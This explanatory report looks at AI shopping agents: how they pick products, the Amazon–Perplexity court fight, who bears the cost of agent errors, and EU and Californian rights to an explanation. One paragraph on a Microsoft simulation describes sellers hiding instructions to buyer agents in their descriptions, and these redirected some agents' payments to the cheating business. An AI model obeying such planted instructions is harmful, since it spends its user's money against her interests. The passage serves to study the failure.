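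The remedies require different amounts of time and work, so they seem to suit different situations. If answering a question takes ten seconds, a user could answer nearly 14 in the extra time that people spent on several analyses. Asking therefore takes less of the user's time when the agent can identify a few questions that matter. But the agent has to wait for the answers, which is a problem if the user is away. Users can review alternatives when they return, but the agent has to do extra work to produce them. This is practical for ticket prices but less so for a program that takes an hour to write. Cards suit people who would be watching the agent anyway.

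An agent could also combine the remedies by asking about anything hard to reverse and showing alternatives for the rest. The path-map experiment is less informative about how well an agent would do this, because experts had prepared the nine analyses and a real agent would have to think of the alternatives itself. If it never considered that some children might live outside the state, it would neither ask about residency nor include it in the map. A separate model writing decision cards could overlook residency too.

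Researchers could compare the three remedies directly by randomly assigning people to one of them or to an ordinary agent. Participants would get a class list with home addresses and use the agent to find the ticket price. Each person would have one correct answer, which would depend on information the agent lacked. The researchers could measure how many people found the right price, how long they took and how many irrelevant questions or cards they had to deal with. If 30% of people found the right price with one version and 50% with another, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Four groups would require 372 participants, nearly six times as many as in the path-map and Sidecar experiments combined.

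## Shopping agents that search and pay for the user

When someone asks an AI agent to order a desk lamp, the agent makes choices it doesn't mention, and these determine what the person pays for. Perplexity, an AI search company, has offered such an agent since 2025, as an optional feature of its Comet web browser called the Assistant. Meta launched a rival agent, Muse, in September 2026. Amazon has tried to keep both agents out of its store.

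### One order from request to return

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained for a federal appeals court how one shopping agent works. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for an item, Comet's Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site.

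The table applies that account to an invented order. The buyer asks for "a good desk lamp under $50" but doesn't mention that she needs one that clamps to the edge of her desk, because the desk has no room for a lamp with a base.

| Step | Who decides | What the buyer can see | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The buyer, while the Assistant fills the gaps | Her own words | The conversation |
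| Search | The Assistant picks the search terms | The results, if she is watching | Any screenshots Perplexity keeps |
| Ranking | Amazon | The order and labels, but not the full reasons for them | Amazon's internal data |
| Choice | The Assistant | The chosen lamp and any explanation | The conversation |
| Payment | The buyer if the Assistant asks, otherwise the Assistant | The price | The order and the card statement |
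| Delivery | Amazon or the seller | Tracking information | Her Amazon account |
| Complaint | Amazon for a return, her bank for a card dispute, Perplexity for the Assistant's mistake | Each company's own process | Separate records at each company |

The user's account will list the lamp she bought and its price, but not the page of results from which the Assistant chose it. The same search may produce a different page an hour later.

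Amazon may also find it hard to tell from its record of an order whether the customer or her agent chose the lamp. Browsers normally send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software, but Perplexity decided not to use one that would show Amazon when the Assistant was active.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says it keeps passwords and payment methods in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Both claims could be true, since Meta can store a password that the model never sees.

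### What makes an agent pick one product

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to measure how agents choose. They showed an agent pages of eight Amazon listings, in two rows of four, with each page covering one type of product, such as staplers or office lamps. They told the agent that the shopper had no particular requirements and asked it to choose something suitable for a typical person.

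The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. This let them separate the effect of a label from the product's quality. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all old models by late 2026.

The statistical model, a conditional logit, gives each feature a coefficient β. Adding the feature to one product multiplies the odds that the agent picks it by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient of the "Overall Pick" label was 1.06, so the label multiplies the odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9. If a lamp has a 10% chance of being picked, its odds are 1:9, and the label raises them to 2.9:9, a probability of about 24%.

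The table shows how each change affects a product that starts with a 10% chance. The last two rows are calculations from the published coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
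| Same move, with a "Sponsored" label | 25% | 20% | 11% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose advertised products, but an advertisement that moved a product to the top row still improved its chances overall. The shop also awards the "Overall Pick" label, so it can influence an agent that the buyer thinks of as independent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, a seller whose product gained that label could raise the product's price by 138% without losing sales.

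Within a row, GPT-4.1 tended to choose products in the first column, Claude those in the middle two, and Gemini those in the third and fourth. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the order still mattered when they received the products as a plain data list with no page layout. Telling them to prioritise price did make them more sensitive to it.

The agents were much better at following conditions the shopper had stated. The newest models in the study almost always respected a budget, colour or brand. But when one listing was slightly cheaper and otherwise identical, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 28.7% of the time. The lamp buyer would therefore probably get a lamp under $50, as she asked, and could easily check that, but she would find it much harder to notice that the same lamp was available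 for $2 less.

Her choice of agent would also affect what she bought. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25% of the time. Updating a model can also change what it picks. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

Sellers can exploit these preferences. In another experiment, an AI system was shown competitors' sales and told to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised an office lamp's share by 16.3 points when GPT-4.1 was shopping.

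The mock shop had no detailed product pages, and the agents could not look beyond eight results. The study also did not compare the agents with human shoppers, who favour items at the top of a page too. A single update reversed one model's preference, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

### Agents that take the first offer

Microsoft researchers studied a different arrangement, in which the buyer's agent negotiates with agents that represent businesses. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for fictional customers had to find restaurants or contractors, question them and accept an offer. The largest market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Eric Horvitz, who devised the threshold rule for acting on a guess, advised on the project.

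The researchers scored each purchase as the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a meal is worth $30 to a customer who wants outdoor seating, and the agent buys it for $14. The utility is $16 if the restaurant has outdoor seating and −$14 if it doesn't.

All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. The paper's abstract describes a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, but the smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

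When offers differ in price, a shopping agent that takes the first acceptable one can cost the buyer money. If one seller offers a lamp for $42 and a slower one would have offered it for $34, the buyer pays $8 more and may never know that the second offer existed. If agents bought this way, sellers would have more reason to invest in fast replies than in lower prices.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results, although both strongly favored certain positions in the mock shop. The results may differ because agents here could exchange messages with several businesses before choosing, while agents in the mock shop had to choose directly from the page.

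When the researchers gave the agents 100 search results instead of three, consumer welfare (the customers' total utility) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found, so an agent's claim to have searched 100 shops would be weak evidence that it had compared them.

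Some businesses in the simulation also tried to cheat by inventing awards, posting fake reviews or hiding instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but hidden instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the cheating business. These models are old too, and the businesses and customers were synthetic, so the results are better evidence of which failures a buyer should worry about than of how often a current agent would make them.

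### Amazon and Perplexity in court

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the startup's AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon claims that the companies had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. In court, the two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

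Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 the district court temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order also told Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained through that access. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

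On 4 August the appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, overturned the order. Only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The federal law applies to a person who gains access, and the judges regarded the Assistant as a tool, so they concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

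The decision was narrow. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) emphasises that it depended on how this particular product worked and left Amazon free to try other claims, including breach of contract. Under the opinion, Amazon can also still regulate access through its customer terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

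Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss that complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling dismissed part of Amazon's case but allowed its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 1 December 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Neither company has won the case, and the August decision does not give every shopping agent a right to use every shop.

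### Whether an agent should identify itself

Amazon argues that companies whose agents buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares these companies to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. It also says that agents bypass the personalised parts of its store and may not find customers the best price or delivery option.

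When Amazon began blocking Muse in September, it told customers in a popup that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The customers had accepted those conditions themselves, but a user may not know that her agent has put her in breach of them until she sees the popup.

Perplexity argues that the Assistant belongs to the user, who should be free to choose any AI. It compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Perplexity says Amazon is hostile because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

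Neither comparison fits well. A delivery app places orders through its own business, while the Assistant uses the customer's existing Amazon account. Safari fills in a form but doesn't decide which lamp to buy. Perplexity's remark about advertising is also too simple, because the agents in the mock shop noticed "Sponsored" labels and responded to better positions, which advertising can buy.

There is a good case for requiring agents to identify themselves. Amazon could then investigate fraud more easily, and its records would show whether the buyer or her agent chose the lamp. But the same user-agent string would let Amazon block the agent, and Amazon has sold AI agents of its own since 2025. Lawmakers could require agents to identify themselves while allowing shops to refuse them only for specific reasons, such as a security risk. That would protect the buyer's choice of agent but reduce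 a shop's freedom to decide how it does business.

The buyer chose Perplexity's agent, but Perplexity runs the servers that direct it. Even an agent that identifies itself to Amazon could favour sellers that paid its provider, so the buyer also needs to know about any such payments.

### Who pays for the wrong lamp

If the Assistant buys a lamp that matches Amazon's description but doesn't fit on the buyer's desk, it is unclear who is responsible. In the access case, Perplexity argued that the Assistant has no intent beyond the user's directions. Under that argument, the mistake would be the buyer's. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other cases, such as a negligence claim.

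US contract law already covers purchases by software. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include a program that orders goods without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or read the terms. According to the drafters' comments, such a program is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results.

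Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. If the buyer accidentally types 11 instead of 1 and the shop's automated checkout gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the order. To do so, she must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the lamps, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop cannot take this right away in its terms.

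This rule fits poorly when someone uses her own agent. It covers an individual's error in dealing with another party's electronic agent, but here the Assistant made the error. Even if a court treated that error as hers, an ordinary checkout page where customers can review an order would probably defeat her claim. The Assistant might have clicked through that page before she saw it.

If section 10 doesn't apply, she has to rely on other law, including the law of mistake. Mistake is most likely to help her when the shop knew or should have known that something was wrong. An order for 1,000 lamps from a private customer might qualify, but Amazon would have no reason to question an order for one lamp.

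A card dispute would probably fail as well. US law lets credit card holders dispute charges they did not authorise and goods the seller did not deliver as agreed, usually within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. This buyer authorised the purchase of a lamp and received the one her agent ordered. She would have a better argument if she had asked the Assistant only to find a lamp and it had bought one anyway. The bank might reply that she had given the Assistant access to her card, and the rules refer to unauthorised use by another "person", which does not clearly include software.

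She could complain to the agent's provider, but its terms may limit what she can recover. In its 2025 terms of use, for example, OpenAI offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If she could prove that the company was liable, the cap would be high enough to cover the price of a lamp. But a user of a free service whose agent mistakenly booked a $1,500 flight could recover at most $100 under that cap.

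Better records would help the buyer in some disputes and hurt her in others. Bansal and colleagues describe a Google protocol that uses cryptographically signed "mandates" to handle payments initiated by agents. If a mandate showed that she had authorised any desk lamp under $50, it would help her contest a $90 lamp, but it would also be evidence against her if she contested one under $50.

A return is her most practical remedy because she doesn't have to prove whose fault the mistake was. In the United States, whether she can return something usually depends on the shop's policy. Consumers in the European Union can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, with exceptions such as hotel bookings for specific dates. A mistake is much harder to fix when the purchase is for a particular day, as with the aquarium tickets in the previous section.

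### When the shop's own chatbot is wrong

A buyer has a stronger case when the seller's own system misleads them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page saying that the airline did not give bereavement refunds after travel.

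Moffatt bought his tickets, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

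Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so the case also shows why records matter. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

The lamp buyer's situation differs because she chose the agent and Amazon did not control it. If the Assistant wrongly told her that the lamp had a clamp, Amazon could answer that its listing was accurate. She might argue that Perplexity was negligent, as Moffatt argued about Air Canada, but Perplexity could point to the terms she had accepted. *Moffatt* does not settle how a court would decide that claim.

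In a market like Microsoft's simulation, her agent might instead get the false information from the seller's agent. The seller's position would then be closer to Air Canada's. The seller might still argue that the buyer herself never saw or relied on the statement, so a transcript of the agents' exchange would be important evidence.

### What a confirmation screen can control

An agent could avoid some of these problems by showing the buyer a screen before it pays, such as "Desk lamp, black, $42. Buy?" She can then catch a wrong colour, quantity or price. If the screen includes a photograph, she may also notice the base. The screen lets her decide whether to buy the lamp, but it gives her very little control over how the agent chose it.

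The screen would look the same if the agent had picked the lamp because it was at the top of the page or because its seller replied first, or if an identical lamp cost $40. She wouldn't learn what was wrong by declining, and the agent might then offer another lamp chosen the same way. People also tend to approve routine requests, as they did in the experiment with Claude Code's permission prompts.

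The screen can even weaken the buyer's position later, because her approval would make it harder to claim that the agent had no authority to pay. Under section 10 of UETA, a customer can lose the right to cancel if she had a chance to correct her error, and the drafters' comments give a confirmation screen as an example. That rule covers the shop's screen, not one from the buyer's own agent, but in either case a company could use her click as evidence against her even if she lacked the information to choose well.

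In May 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published guidance on a new rule for live-event tickets and short-term lodging, which requires businesses to include mandatory fees in the total price they display. Full prices would help a user compare two hotels only if the shopping agent showed both options.

For the lamp, a few more details would make the confirmation much more useful:

- "Has a base; you didn't say whether you wanted a clamp."
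- "Chosen from eight results, including three clamp lamps."
- "Cheapest similar lamp: $36."
- "The seller paid for this position. Free returns for 30 days."

The first line would probably be enough for this buyer, because it connects the choice to something only she knows. The agent could write it only if it had noticed the difference, and she would have to trust it to describe the alternatives fairly. Knowing whether she could return the item would help her decide how carefully to check. She could approve a returnable lamp quickly and look at the alternatives before buying a non-refundable ticket.

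## Legal rights to explanation and to contest automated decisions

The lamp buyer could return her lamp, but she had no obvious way to make anyone tell her why the agent had chosen it. If a computer had refused her a loan in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would have given her the right to an explanation and to ask for a person to reconsider. But the GDPR was written for decisions that an organisation makes about a person, while an assistant mostly acts for the person who uses it.

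### What the GDPR gives a person

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It needs stronger grounds to use sensitive data, such as health information.

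Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The organisation normally has a month to reply.

Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only gives people a right they have to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler thought the choice had far-reaching consequences (*Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, 2022). If people had to invoke the right, a bank could automate every refusal until a customer objected. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it.

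### When a credit score counts as a decision

That ruling was the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

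The court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. SCHUFA's scoring could therefore be an automated decision in itself, even though a bank made the final decision on the loan.

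The court wanted to avoid a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculated the score. OQ could ask the bank instead, but a bank generally doesn't know.

The ruling depends on the lender drawing "strongly" on the score, and the court did not say how strongly. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the least clear part of the case is whether the score counts as a decision, and the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. The ruling might be different for a lender that weighs the score against several other factors.

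### What an explanation must contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

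The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

The CJEU ruled that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain any difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the one it had sent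 to CK.

A reasoning trace from an AI agent would probably fail this test on its own, because it is a long account of steps and can leave out what influenced the answer, as Anthropic's experiments with hints showed. The "actually applied" standard is also hard for language model providers to meet, because they may not know why a model gave a particular answer, and the court did not accept complexity as an excuse.

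A company also cannot refuse an explanation just because it would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

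The EU had not amended either article by late 2026, although the European Commission had proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendment would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This has some logic, because an employee can always assess a loan application by hand, so under a strict test of necessity online lenders could rarely use the contract exception. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objected that automation could become lawful "simply because the business model depends on it". She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns for stronger privacy law.

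The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, dropped the change in its first draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, lists more than a dozen changes to the GDPR, none of them to Article 22. The governments agreed their position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarise it without mentioning a change to the article. The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before the two sides could negotiate, so the Commission's wording could return.

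Under the Council's position, however, a company could treat a request under Article 15 as excessive if it could demonstrate "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many nearly identical requests solely to harm the company. Some governments had wanted companies to need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was abusive, but the June note from the Council of the EU opposed this because it would weaken people's rights.

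The position also includes a rule on pseudonymised data, which identifies people by a code instead of a name. *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, from The Paypers, reports an analysis by the privacy group noyb, which fears that user IDs and similar codes would often fall outside the GDPR. Lewis Silkin describes the rule more mildly, as a clarification for recipients who have no reasonable means of identifying the person. On that reading, an assistant's provider would keep its duties towards its account holders, but a company that received only a code from the provider might have none.

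The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but a 2025 law replaces Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions, with safeguards, unless they use sensitive data.

### Explanation and disclosure under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or sort job applicants. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

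Article 86 covers decisions in which an employee has the final say, which Article 22 often does not cover. But Article 86 does not include a right to contest the decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows this, and the article does not require the provider to say which model replied or what that model assumed. Article 50 also requires organisations to tell people when they are subject to emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A system that infers distress or intent from the meaning of typed words falls outside that definition.

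The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under product safety law. The delay does not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

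Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its own start date appears to have passed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that its credit model will not legally be high-risk until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles this, a refused borrower would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### California's rules

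California's privacy regulator completed rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in September 2025, and businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. A business must notify people before using it on them, let them opt out, and explain on request how the technology reached its output and how the business used that output. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

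The EU prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies, while California allows them until the person opts out. California's list of significant decisions is easier to apply than the GDPR's "similarly significantly affects", but it leaves out most of what people ask an assistant to do. The list also covers fewer loans than it seems to, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information subject to the federal financial privacy law.

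### Applying the conditions to assistants and agents

The table shows how the three conditions from the SCHUFA case apply to five events, most of them from earlier examples. All the users are assumed to live in the EU.

| Event | A decision about the person? | Automated only? | Legal or similarly significant effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant searches only for vegetarian restaurants because of a mistaken memory | Arguably, because it rests on a guess about the user's diet | Yes | No | No |
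| An agent buys a ticket for the wrong Saturday | Doubtful | Yes, unless the user approved the date | Yes, because the user is now party to a contract | Unsettled |
| A safety router sends a message to another model | Arguably, because it rests on a guess about the user's state of mind | Yes | Rarely | Usually not |
| A bank's software refuses a loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent enters the wrong income on the loan form | Doubtful | Yes, unless the applicant checked it | Yes, if the bank relies on it | Unsettled |

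Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover the restaurant search, because missing a good grill affects the man far less than losing a loan would. He could still use Article 15 to get a copy of what the assistant's provider has stored about him, and Article 16 to have mistakes corrected, since neither right depends on Article 22.

The ticket is harder to classify. Buying it creates a contract, so it has a legal effect, and the CJEU reads "decision" broadly enough to cover acts that affect people in many ways. But the GDPR's preamble describes a decision as one that evaluates "personal aspects" of someone, such as their health, reliability or finances. An agent that picks the wrong Saturday for "next weekend" has misread the traveller's request without evaluating her in this way. The provider could also argue that she bought the ticket herself, using its software as a tool, much as Perplexity argued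 about its shopping agent.

If she had clicked "Buy", the provider would also say that a human made the decision. European regulators do not accept a token check by a company employee as human involvement. They had in mind a bank clerk who approves whatever the computer recommends, and it is unclear how their reasoning would apply to a customer who approves her own purchase without enough information.

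Winning the argument might not help her much. She would gain the right to have someone at the provider look at the mistake, but that person could not make the airline refund the fare.

OpenAI's safety router comes closer to the processing that the GDPR's drafters worried about, because it checks for signs of acute distress and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated analysis of a person's health or behaviour. Still, the result is usually one reply from a different model. A court might find the effect significant if the user was in a crisis and the reply changed what they did. The inference that the user was in distress might then count as health data, which Article 22 allows in an automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. OpenAI could therefore have the most trouble justifying a switch when switching does the most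 good. Its estimates of which users are under 18 fit Article 22 better, because their effects last longer.

### A loan application with the agent's mistake in it

The clearest case is a bank's automatic refusal of an online credit application, which the GDPR's preamble gives as an example. If an AI agent filled in the form, the applicant has a right to an explanation from the bank, and that explanation might reveal a mistake the agent made.

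Suppose a user asks an agent to apply for a loan with repayments of €750 a month. The bank's software refuses any loan whose repayments would exceed 30% of the applicant's income. The user earns €2,700 a month, so the repayments would take about 28% of her income and she should qualify. But the agent copies an income of €2,100 from an old payslip, which raises the calculated share to about 36%, and the software refuses her.

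The bank could follow the CJEU's suggestion and tell her that an income of €2,500 would have been enough. She earns more than that, so she would know the figure on the form was wrong. She could then correct it and contest the refusal. A copy of the bank's formula would have helped her less, because the formula was right.

The bank cannot tell the applicant why the agent used an old payslip. Only the agent's provider might know. The CJEU was concerned about a similar gap in the SCHUFA case, where the bank made the final decision but another company held the information needed to explain it. A lawyer could argue that the agent's entry, like SCHUFA's score, determined the outcome and should itself count as a decision.

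There are good objections to this argument. OQ had not asked SCHUFA to assess her, but this applicant chose the agent and could have read the form before it went to the bank. The agent also copied a fact about her rather than predicting anything. The argument would be stronger if the form asked for her monthly spending and the agent estimated it from her e-mails and past conversations. That would be profiling, and the bank might rely heavily on the result. The CJEU has not yet ruled on an agent that supplies information on behalf of the person it concerns.

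In both credit cases, the customer knew from the refusal that there was something to ask about. When an interface misreads a request, the user often sees no sign of the error and so has no reason to ask for an explanation. A right that depends on the user asking does little in that situation.

### Extending the rights or relying on other law

The legal philosopher Claudio Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest should shape how designers build automated systems. He sees it as more than a right to human intervention or to a general objection to the outcome. He was writing about decisions under Article 22, but the idea would suit assistants too. A contestable assistant would show the traveller which Saturday it had chosen and let her change the date before it paid.

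Extending Article 22 as it stands would work less well, because human review is too slow and expensive for small mistakes. If an assistant handled a billion requests a day and one in 10,000 led to a ten-minute review, the provider would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days. Most of them would be reviewing minor requests, such as restaurant searches, that the user could have corrected in seconds.

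The alternative is to treat a misread request as a faulty service under contract, consumer and product liability law. This avoids the question of whether the assistant made a decision about its user. Under EU consumer law, a digital service must match its contract and do what people can reasonably expect of such a service. If it doesn't, the consumer can have it fixed and, if that fails, get a price reduction or end the contract. These rules also cover many free services that collect personal data in return. A provider that had to compensate people for bad results would have a reason to prevent those results, and it could choose the cheapest way to do so.

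Those remedies are weak for the mistakes that assistants typically make. Booking the wrong Saturday once may not show that the whole service was faulty, especially if the provider warned users to check its work, and a price reduction on a free service is worth nothing. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly cover software and do not require the victim to prove negligence. But they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a traveller who lost only the price of a ticket could not use them.

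A claim for a faulty service also requires evidence of what went wrong, and a right to an explanation could supply it. The *Dun & Bradstreet* standard would suit a misread request because it requires a short account of the data that mattered and of what would have changed the result. For the ticket, the assistant could write, "I took 'next weekend' to mean the 14th; flying on the 7th would have cost €40 less." A legislator could require assistants to give such an account whether or not the effect on the user was significant. The account would have to appear with the answer, because a reply a month later would come after the flight.
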